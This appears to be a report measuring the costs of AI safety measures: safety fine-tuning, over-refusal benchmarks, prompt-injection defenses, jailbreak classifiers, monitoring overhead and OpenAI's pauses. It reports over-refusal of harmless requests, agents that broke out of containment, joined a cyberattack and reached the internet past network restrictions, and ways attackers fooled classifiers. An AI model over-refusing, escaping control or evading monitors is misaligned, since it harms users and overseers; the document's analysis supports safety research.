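Coarse approximations waste capability here as well. CaMeLoT checks a plan before it runs and treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times. This covers every real possibility but can block safe plans, just as the spacecraft's box-shaped tube allowed for errors that could not occur. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a small model's completion rate fell from 53% to 29% when the researchers switched on data rules, which rejected about 53% of runs. Of 949 attacks, four had still succeeded without the rules, and the rules stopped those four. *SPA* suggests labeling individual fields and setting separate requirements for each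 argument of a tool, so that one untrusted item doesn't block a whole plan.

Even a perfect planner would not recover all of the lost capability. If a user asks an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, the task requires what the guarantee forbids. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depend on data the agent has yet to read in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Some of these tasks can still be done safely, for example if the planner needs only a yes or no from the untrusted text. For others, the agent has to ask the user or give up. CapLite asks for confirmation when a necessary recipient or amount appears only in untrusted data. Each such request counted as a failure in the tests, but these requests made up only 8–12% of CapLite's failures. Poor planning by small models caused most of the gap between CapLite and the undefended agent.

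The capability lost to a safety constraint varies with both the model and the benchmark. Under CaMeL, Fable 5 lost 7 points on the adapted AgentDojo tasks and 21 on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, while GPT-4.1 lost 40 and 17. A developer who changes an agent's model, tools or rules has to run the tasks again to measure the new loss, because it can't be calculated the way an engineer can calculate the cart's new top speed after halving the disturbance.

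## Measuring what safety training costs a language model

CaMeL and similar designs restrict what a model can do without changing the model. Developers also train the model itself to decline harmful requests. This safety training can damage unrelated abilities, such as solving math problems, and can make the model decline harmless requests. Researchers measure both effects by testing the model before and after training.

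### The procedure

A researcher tests the same model before and after safety training on ordinary problems, harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful. The comparison shows whether the training reduced harmful answers, and whether it had the drawbacks of lowering the model's ability or making it refuse more harmless requests. A report needs all of these results, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect safety score.

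Training a model on any narrow set of examples can weaken its other abilities, whatever the examples teach, so comparing a model before and after safety training can overstate the capability lost to safety itself. Training a second copy of the starting model for as long on harmless examples in the same style would separate the effect of the safety content from the effect of narrow training.

Small tests give noisy scores. AIME 2024, a math competition that many of these studies use, has only 30 problems. If a model solves 40% of such problems on average, its score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a single run could easily give about 30% or 50%.

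Refusals can also distort the ability scores. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. One counted every refusal as a failure, and the other included answers from the weaker model that takes over when Fable's safeguards activate. In its tests for dangerous abilities, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get an upper limit on what the model could do, according to a passage of its system card quoted in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*. Each rule can be right for its purpose, but the researcher has to use the same one before and after safety training.

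In 2021, Askell and colleagues studied whether aligned models were weaker than unaligned ones. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper reported "minimal regressions" on standard language tests after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026). In 2024, Lin and colleagues studied RLHF systematically. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists the abilities that suffered, including translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy Lin and colleagues found was to average the model's weights from before and after the training, though a slight loss remained.

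### Reasoning models before and after

Models that reason in writing before they answer can lose much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that other researchers had made from Alibaba's Qwen-32B-instruct. In each run, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 1,000 examples from one of two safety datasets, going through the examples five times. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal, while SafeChain's answers contain a long chain of reasoning.

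| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but also removed more ability than the reasoning training had added. A likely reason for the loss is that every DirectRefusal example taught the model to think briefly. SafeChain removed less ability but left almost a third of the answers harmful. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 chips, so lost ability was almost its only downside.

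The average gives the 30 problems in AIME as much weight as the 500 in MATH500. Of the 7.1 points lost with SafeChain, 3.3 come from three AIME problems. If every question counted equally, the loss would be 5.2 points instead of 7.1 with SafeChain, and 36.8 instead of 30.9 with DirectRefusal.

Huang and colleagues also tried two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen model. After training on SafeChain, LIMO32B lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer; its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek's model lost only 1 point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model, and they guessed that familiar-looking data does less damage.

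These figures come from a deliberately simple training method. The safety data contained no ordinary problems to maintain the model's skills, and the study did not count refusals of harmless requests. Not all of the harmful requests are serious. One that Huang and colleagues print is for a Spanish swear word, which a language learner might want to know.

### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the guess about familiar data. Safety datasets usually contain reasoning written by another model or by people, so they had the model rephrase each example in its own words before training on it. They kept the original example when the new version was too long or commented on the instructions instead of following them.

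They used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to an average of 38.3% of harmful requests across three safety tests.

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, plain fine-tuning | Reasoning, own words | Share of the loss recovered | Safe answers, plain | Safe answers, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
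| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

The gains of 30.2 and 21.2 percentage points on the first two datasets are large. Xie and colleagues found that the loss of reasoning grew as the training data moved further from the model's own writing. A better method recovered much of the reasoning lost under plain fine-tuning with almost the same safety, so that part of the loss was like excess conservatism in control. A loss of 9 to 16 points remained.

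On DirectRefusal, unsafe answers to WildJailbreak, a set of requests written to get around a model's training, rose from 1.2% to 8.8%. Measured safety can also depend heavily on the choice of test. After training on R1-ACT, the model gave safe answers to 98.4% of requests on the three main tests but harmful answers to 40% of requests on a fourth.

The reasoning tests have a problem too. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any safety training, half the 57.4% that the ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering together, so the score may partly measure whether the model finished within that limit.

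Ten examples were enough to train the model to refuse harmful requests effectively. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and needed only a little training to refuse them. If so, training on a thousand examples may do a lot of unnecessary damage.

### Training for safety and reasoning together

*SAVeR²* describes a method that mostly replaces imitation with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a harmful request, and GPT-4o grades them. A response earns reward if its reasoning recognizes the danger, nothing in it is harmful, its final answer matches the reasoning, and it offers something useful, such as a safe alternative. During the same training, the model also solves math, coding and general problems with checkable answers.

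Each training step produces two directions for changing the model's parameters, one that improves safety (s) and one that improves reasoning (r). If they partly oppose each other, so that their dot product s·r is negative, the method removes the opposing part of the safety direction:

s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) r.

Suppose r = (1, 0) and s = (−0.5, 1). Then s·r = −0.5, and s′ = (0, 1). The step still improves safety but no longer pushes against reasoning. This guarantee is exact only for infinitely small steps. For real steps, the paper bounds the possible loss by a sum that grows with the square of the step size.

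On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while average ability fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. That ability average includes a larger drop on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 39.8% to 33.7%. On DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

The correction to the safety direction explains only part of the result. Without it, the 7B model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Plain fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered this model's average ability score by 4 points, compared with 17 points for s1.1-7B in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different tests, but the gap suggests that the loss depends as much on how well the data suits the model as on the data itself.

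The larger drawback was that the model refused more harmless prompts. Averaged over three benchmarks, the 7B model refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterward. A version also trained on harmless prompts refused 22.3%, and its safety score on two tests was 96.1% instead of 99.0%. The small loss of ability was published with safety scores that match those of the version trained without harmless prompts, so it was probably measured on a model that refused almost half of these prompts.

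### Refusals of harmless requests

Benchmarks for over-refusal contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In one example from OR-Bench, a user asks for help creating a website for "debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech", and Meta's Llama-3-8B declines.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) contains the most recent scores for leading companies' models. In August 2026, Jordan gave six models each prompt once and counted an answer as a refusal only if two other models both judged it to be one. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

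| Model | XSTest (250 prompts) | OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | FalseReject (1,187) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, including blocked requests | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

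XSTest, an older benchmark, no longer separates these models, since one prompt out of 250 is 0.4%. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject still do.

The second row includes requests that Anthropic's separate classifier stopped before the model finished answering. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as having among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Jordan's figures agree if only the model's own refusals count, but Opus 5 ranks fourth of six on OR-Bench-Hard if the blocked requests are included. The difference is unlikely to matter to users, who get no answer in either case.

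These percentages are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often an ordinary user is refused, because the benchmarks consist of prompts likely to trigger refusals. The 2025 rates were far lower on Anthropic's own set of harmless requests about sensitive topics: 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, according to *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*.

The count also depends on what the researcher calls a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale that runs from a direct answer to a shutdown that rejects even safe related requests. At level 2, the model hedges or declines the exact request but offers a useful alternative, which one researcher might count as help and another as refusal. Searching for stock phrases is even less reliable. Over all 7,664 of Jordan's prompts, including harmful ones, this method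 put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often apologizes first and then answers. It put Opus 5's rate at 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%, because Opus words its refusals more conversationally.

A model can be safer without refusing more harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones across 21 open models, most of them older. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones.

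That comparison is between models with very different training, though. A developer adjusting one line of models may still face a tradeoff. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports, by contrast, that the model rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

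An average refusal rate can also hide differences between groups. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall and 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Al Hasan and Biswas quote a related model refusing to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

### A geometric theory of the tax

All of these experiments measure the capability loss only after training. Young proposes a way to estimate it beforehand. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety and each ability correspond to directions in that space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Moving the point along the safety direction would then make the model safer, and moving it along the math direction would make it better at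 math.

Let v be the safety direction, with length 1, and let C be the capability subspace, meaning every direction that one can make by combining the ability directions. Projecting v onto C gives the part of v that lies within C, like a shadow on a floor. Young defines the alignment tax rate as the squared length of that shadow:

τ = ‖P_C v‖².

With a single ability at an angle α to safety, τ = cos²α. At 60° the cosine is 0.5, so τ = 0.25. At 90°, τ = 0, so training can improve safety without affecting the ability.

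Suppose training can move the model a distance B. If the ability must stay exactly the same, the largest possible safety gain is B√(1−τ). At 60°, the rate τ is 0.25 and the largest gain is 0.87B, which is 13% less than if the ability didn't matter. A rate of 0.25 doesn't mean that the model loses a quarter of its ability.

Squaring also removes the sign, so τ measures how closely safety and ability are linked but not whether a safety gain raises or lowers ability. Moving the full distance B straight toward safety improves the ability by 0.5B at 60° and reduces it by 0.5B at 120°, yet τ is 0.25 in both cases. Young writes that at τ = 1 any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but by the paper's own equations this is true only if the two directions are opposite. If they are the same, τ is also 1, but safety and ability rise together.

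The theory predicts that only part of the tax will shrink as models grow. Some overlap occurs only because a model has to fit many unrelated features into limited space. If those features point in random directions, m unrelated abilities in d dimensions add about m/d to the tax rate, so forty abilities in 4,096 dimensions would add about 1%. Other overlap comes from the tasks themselves. Persuading and manipulating people both require predicting how a reader will react, so Young expects that part of the tax to remain at any size. Researchers could test this by measuring the rate for each ability in small and large models of the same family.

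Young hasn't run that test, and concedes that any theory with an adjustable angle would fit the earlier results equally well. The theory describes small changes and average behavior, so it doesn't cover users who search for weak points. It mainly treats safety as one direction, based on earlier evidence about refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), however, argues that refusal involves more than one. Young's equations allow for several directions, but measuring them would be harder.

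### Can the tax be negative?

In Young's geometry, safety training improves an ability whenever the angle between them is less than 90°. Some alignment researchers think this already happens. Their main example is RLHF, which made GPT-4 more useful and less likely to give dangerous answers than the base model. Companies adopted RLHF largely because customers preferred the result. Techniques like this would spread even among developers who care little about safety, which is why their supporters want to find more of them.

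Critics reply that RLHF trains a model both to be helpful and to refuse some requests. The improvement comes from the helpfulness training, and a developer could keep that and drop the refusal training. Each refusal still withholds something a user asked for. Likewise, thinking through consequences before acting may make an agent more capable, but checking for ethical problems as well as practical ones takes a little longer.

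The critics are right that a safety constraint can't raise the highest achievable performance, because a model without the constraint could always behave like the constrained one. But real training doesn't reach that maximum, and a method invented for safety may bring a model closer to it, much as the anti-spin system let some race cars set faster laps.

In *SAVeR²*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average ability score rose from 45.9% to 47.4% after safety training. The training also included math and coding problems, which may explain the whole increase, so the higher score doesn't show whether the safety training itself helped or hurt the model's abilities.

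A fairer test would give two copies of the same model the same helpfulness training, but give only one the safety training. Anthropic already uses "helpful-only" versions of its models, without safeguards, in some of its evaluations. If the copy with safety training did better on the same ability tests and refused no more harmless requests, the safety training itself would have a negative tax.

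## Measuring the cost of safeguards in deployment and training runs

Safety training changes a model's weights, but developers also use safeguards that leave the weights unchanged, such as a classifier that checks the model's answers, a monitor that tracks an agent's actions, or a rule that blocks internet access. These safeguards lead to extra computing, refused requests and delay. Together, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for all three.

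### Classifiers around a chatbot

The best-documented safeguard is a pair of classifiers that Anthropic researchers built against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes them. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, mostly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They used a language model to generate many example conversations from the list, then trained the classifiers on those. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

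A prototype safeguard held up well against more than 3,000 hours of jailbreak attempts by outside testers, but it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical. An adjusted version reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals in Claude's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The refusal figure is rough because it amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant.

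Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut both costs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers had found that an answer can look innocent when a classifier reads it without the question, so the new classifier reads both together. Running it on every exchange would have used more computing than the 2025 version did. To avoid this, the researchers first check each exchange with a probe, which needs much less computing because it does a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer. Only exchanges that the probe flags go on to the full classifier.

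This arrangement used one fortieth of the computing needed to run the new classifier on all traffic. Anthropic estimates the remaining overhead at about 1%, and the refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05%. Testers attacked the system for more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness.

Suppose that in a two-stage design, the probe adds 0.5% to the computing for each exchange, the full classifier adds 30%, and the probe passes 2% of exchanges to the classifier. The average overhead is 0.5% + 0.02 × 30%, or 1.1%. The design also reduces refusals, because a false alarm from the probe only causes the full classifier to check the exchange. Developers can therefore make the probe very sensitive. But the classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses, because it never receives them. If the probe catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the classifier catches 95% of those it receives,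 the system catches about 93%.

If the newer system protects at least as well as the old one, most of the 23.7% was excess caution. The testing hours don't prove that it does, because the two rounds used different attackers and rules, but nothing in the results suggests that Anthropic lowered that figure by weakening protection.

Some people can face a much higher refusal rate than the 0.05% average. If all of those refusals fell on the 1% of requests that concern chemistry and biology, a chemist would have one request in 20 refused. In Jordan's tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's separate classifier blocked many harmless prompts that looked harmful.

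### OpenAI's slowdown

Classifiers on a finished product add a little to the cost of each answer, but safeguards during development can stop the work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke out of their closed environment and took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the company's response to the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then went through the other workloads one at a time. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) dates that halt to late July.

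A second problem arose on August 7, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity skill defined in the company's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the policy had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point, and the company had never before paused any development over safety.

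The two-week figure understates how much work stopped. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no restart date, while the company did smaller runs to study the models' behavior and test its safeguards. Many workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity were also waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so other research was delayed more.

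On September 20, a research model found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the company's report as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI wrote that it decided on the wider pause "subsequently", and it disclosed the pause on September 25, so most of the affected work probably stopped for six to eleven days.

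TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not resume training the model that caused the pause and plans to start a fresh run with better alignment measures. OpenAI therefore lost whatever training it cannot reuse, as well as the days of waiting.

Some of the changes are permanent. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web. The model that got out in September was already supposed to be using such a copy, but OpenAI has since strengthened enforcement. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes using the company's strongest models to attack the barriers around its training systems.

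This loss resembles the cart's loss of operating region near the wall. A model that trains on a stored copy can't practice with pages that change or services that respond to what it does. How much this matters depends on how well the copy imitates them, and a model might learn nearly as much from a good imitation.

OpenAI also requires more evidence before it lets work continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required models and their safeguards to pass one review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. It acknowledged that its stronger evidence requirements slow releases, and said it had held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards.

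### The 20% for monitoring

OpenAI's August post also estimated the total overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference computing (the computing used to run models) being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing the further a case goes. The investigators check the model's available reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events for unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

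The 20% overhead applies only to monitored inference, not to everything OpenAI computes. If monitored inference made up half of a company's computing, monitoring would add 10% to the total. For a team with a fixed amount of computing, a 20% overhead reduces monitored work to 1/1.2 of its former level, a loss of about 17%.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for the overhead. The safeguard therefore doesn't raise prices directly, but OpenAI still has to cover the computing some other way, such as by diverting it from research or accepting lower profits.

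Both companies run a check that uses little computing before one that uses much more, yet OpenAI's overhead is about 20 times Anthropic's because the checks do different jobs. Anthropic's classifiers look for a few forbidden subjects in a conversation, while OpenAI's investigators must determine whether an agent did something it shouldn't have over a long series of actions. If an investigation takes twice as much computing as the work it examines, investigating a tenth of the work adds a 20% overhead. OpenAI's system was also only weeks old in August, whereas Anthropic's figure came down from 23.7% after a year of work. OpenAI's may fall too, but not necessarily as far.

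Monitoring uses computing, and its false alarms also take time. When the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. A run with two unnecessary three-hour pauses a week would lose 6 of 168 hours, or 3.6% of its time. The 20% doesn't include this lost time.

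The system that carries out such stops has a similar drawback. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central tool that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The tool also halts output if it fails. This is the safe design, but it means a fault in the tool can stop research even when every model is behaving well.

IT Brief UK reports that the first version of OpenAI's controls on internal use was intentionally conservative and that the company has since tuned it to interfere less. If the tuned version still catches the same behavior, the change removed excess conservatism.

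### Saving the expensive treatment for dangerous actions

Some proposed safeguards, such as having several separately trained models check an action before an agent carries it out, would add far more than 20% overhead. Supporters argue that a developer could reserve such measures for the few actions that might end in disaster, since an agent that tidies a spreadsheet can do little harm.

If a safeguard makes a share p of actions cost k times as much as usual, the total cost rises by p(k − 1). When 1% of actions cost ten times as much, the total rises by 0.01 × 9, or 9%. When every action costs ten times as much, it rises by 900%. When one action in a thousand costs a hundred times as much, it rises by about 10%.

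All of this assumes that the developer can tell which actions are dangerous. In the table, 1% of actions are dangerous, and handling them carefully costs ten times as much as handling them normally. The table does not include the cost of the detector that identifies them.

| How the developer picks actions | Dangerous actions covered | Harmless actions covered | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 100% | 0% | 9% |
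| 1% of actions at random | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Good detector | 90% | 1% | 17% |
| Detector with more false alarms | 90% | 5% | 53% |
| Very cautious detector | 99% | 20% | 187% |
| No selection | 100% | 100% | 900% |

Perfect selection and random selection cost the same, so a low overhead is no evidence that the money is spent checking the right actions. The lower rows show how quickly false alarms reduce the saving. When 5% of harmless actions are flagged, more than four fifths of the expensive checks go to harmless actions. If dangerous actions are much rarer than one in a hundred, false alarms account for nearly the whole cost.

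The dangerous actions a detector misses limit how much harm the safeguards can prevent. Suppose the detector finds 90% of dangerous actions, and the careful treatment prevents 99% of the harm from the actions it receives. Together they prevent 89% of the harm. Improving the treatment to 99.9% raises that to only 90%, while improving the detector to 99% instead raises it to 98%. A developer whose treatment is already very good should usually spend any additional money on the detector.

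OpenAI's experience suggests that developers who choose in advance which work to monitor may miss some of the risks. Before the summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run that used tools. But the models that broke out in July were being tested for their cyber skills. OpenAI's choice of what to monitor therefore seems to have had a gap, although its August post does not make clear whether monitors covered those tests. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol models. By November it was monitoring all internal uses involving tools.

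OpenAI still saves its most resource-intensive investigators for suspicious cases, but it no longer relies on staff to predict which kinds of work will produce them. Any such scheme seems to need a lightweight check on everything, because the dangerous action may come from work that nobody thought to list.

Developers can design systems so that some dangerous actions are easy to find. A company does this when it gives only two people access to its bank account and makes everyone else send them requests. If an agent can send money only through one tool, ordinary code can route every payment, and nothing else, to the resource-intensive check. CapLite similarly required every recipient and amount to appear in the user's request.

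Concentrated safeguards work for actions the designer knows about. In September, OpenAI's model reached the internet by a route the company believed it had closed, so the route had no checkpoint. People who want to misuse a model, and perhaps some models, can also divide a dangerous task into steps that each look harmless. The argument for concentrated safeguards is strongest for payments, deletions and changes to important software, and weakest for escapes and deliberate evasion.

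### What the published figures leave out

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for either. The 20% for monitoring is a share of an amount not given in the post, so it could mean $10 million out of $50 million or $1 billion out of $5 billion.

Lost revenue would be hard to calculate even for the company itself. When a model comes out three weeks late, the company loses less than three weeks of sales, because some customers wait and buy it anyway and others keep paying for the older model. The estimate also depends on when the model would otherwise have come out, which outsiders can't check.

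The length of a pause is a poor measure of how much it slowed research. The loss is smaller than the length implies when staff and chips can move to other projects, and larger when workloads have to queue for new security controls. A useful disclosure would list how much computing capacity sat idle, which runs the company abandoned and how many days each release was delayed.

Refusal rates don't measure how many users left, either. Someone whose request Claude refuses might rephrase it, give up on that question or cancel a subscription, and all three count the same in Anthropic's figures of 0.38% and 0.05%. A developer could measure the difference by turning the classifier off for a random half of its users and comparing cancellations, but then the classifier wouldn't screen dangerous requests from that half. It would be more sensible to wait until the company is replacing a strict classifier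 with a more precise one, then give some users the new one a few weeks early and see whether more of them stay.

The harm that a safeguard prevented is the hardest quantity to measure. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal situations in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. This is decent evidence that the monitoring detects known kinds of misbehavior, but weaker evidence that it detects new kinds, because OpenAI chose situations in which it already knew what had gone wrong.

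A monitor can also catch an action without preventing its consequences. During the September escape, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI was paying for detection that worked, but the failed shutdown wasted much of its value.

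The fall in successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% with Anthropic's classifiers measures protection against artificial attempts. Estimating the harm averted would require knowing how many people seriously try to get help with such weapons, how many would succeed with a model's help, and how many would get the same help elsewhere. A year without an attack provides very little evidence about any of these, since there would probably have been no attack that year without the classifiers either.

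## Deciding how much risk and cost are acceptable

Even if OpenAI knew exactly how much harm its monitoring prevented, it would still have to decide whether that was worth 20% more computing. Regulators in other industries have made decisions like this for decades, mostly by one of three methods.

| | Fixed failure target | As low as reasonably practicable | Cost-benefit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
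| Example | Civil aviation | UK workplaces | US transport rules |
| Test | Catastrophic failures happen at most about once in a billion flight hours | Adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes | Adopt a measure if its benefits exceed its costs, counting each death prevented as $14.2 million |
| Who supplies the numbers | The regulator sets the target, and the manufacturer estimates the failure rate | The employer estimates risk and cost, and the regulator or a court judges the proportion | The government sets the value of preventing a death, and analysts estimate the deaths and costs |
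| If probabilities are unknown | Required design features, tests and expert review | Established good practice, then a presumption in favor of further measures | Repeat the calculation with other assumptions |

### One failure in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. US regulations require such failures to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as an average probability "on the order of" one in a billion per flight hour or less. The target is one in 10 million for failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in 100,000 for those that could cause milder injuries.

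The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation that British regulators began in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They assumed that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in 10 million for all catastrophic system failures. They then assumed that an airplane had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The calculation doesn't include the cost of preventing a failure or the number of people on board. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft built under it and the agency's other design rules have been acceptably safe.

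No manufacturer could confirm such a rate by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers instead calculate it from the rates of smaller failures. If a hidden fault is present a thousandth of the time, and the second failure needed for a crash happens once in a million hours, the two coincide about once in a billion hours. This works only if the failures are independent, so manufacturers also have to look for common causes, such as a fire that damages both parts. With rare exceptions, the FAA also doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't accept a low calculated rate as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

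The FAA drops its probability target where nobody can estimate the probability. It exempts some evacuation equipment because emergencies vary too much, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. It considers the error rates of pilots and mechanics infeasible to calculate, so specialists check whether people would notice a problem and have time to respond. When software is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA expects a stricter development process if a malfunction could do more damage. Language models are more like these exceptions than like parts with known failure rates.

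### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, treats this as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the test, which comes from the 1949 Court of Appeal case *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

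HSE has no formula for when costs become grossly disproportionate to benefits. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors start from costs of up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they start from 2 times the benefits when the risk is low and 10 times when it is high.

HSE usually compares an employer's precautions with good practice, which it agrees on with employers, trade unions and others. If a new technology has no established good practice, the employer has to follow whatever existing practice applies, look for further measures, and adopt them unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate. An employer therefore can't ignore a risk just because its size is unknown. HSE also tells its inspectors not to demand a precaution merely because a few employers have adopted it.

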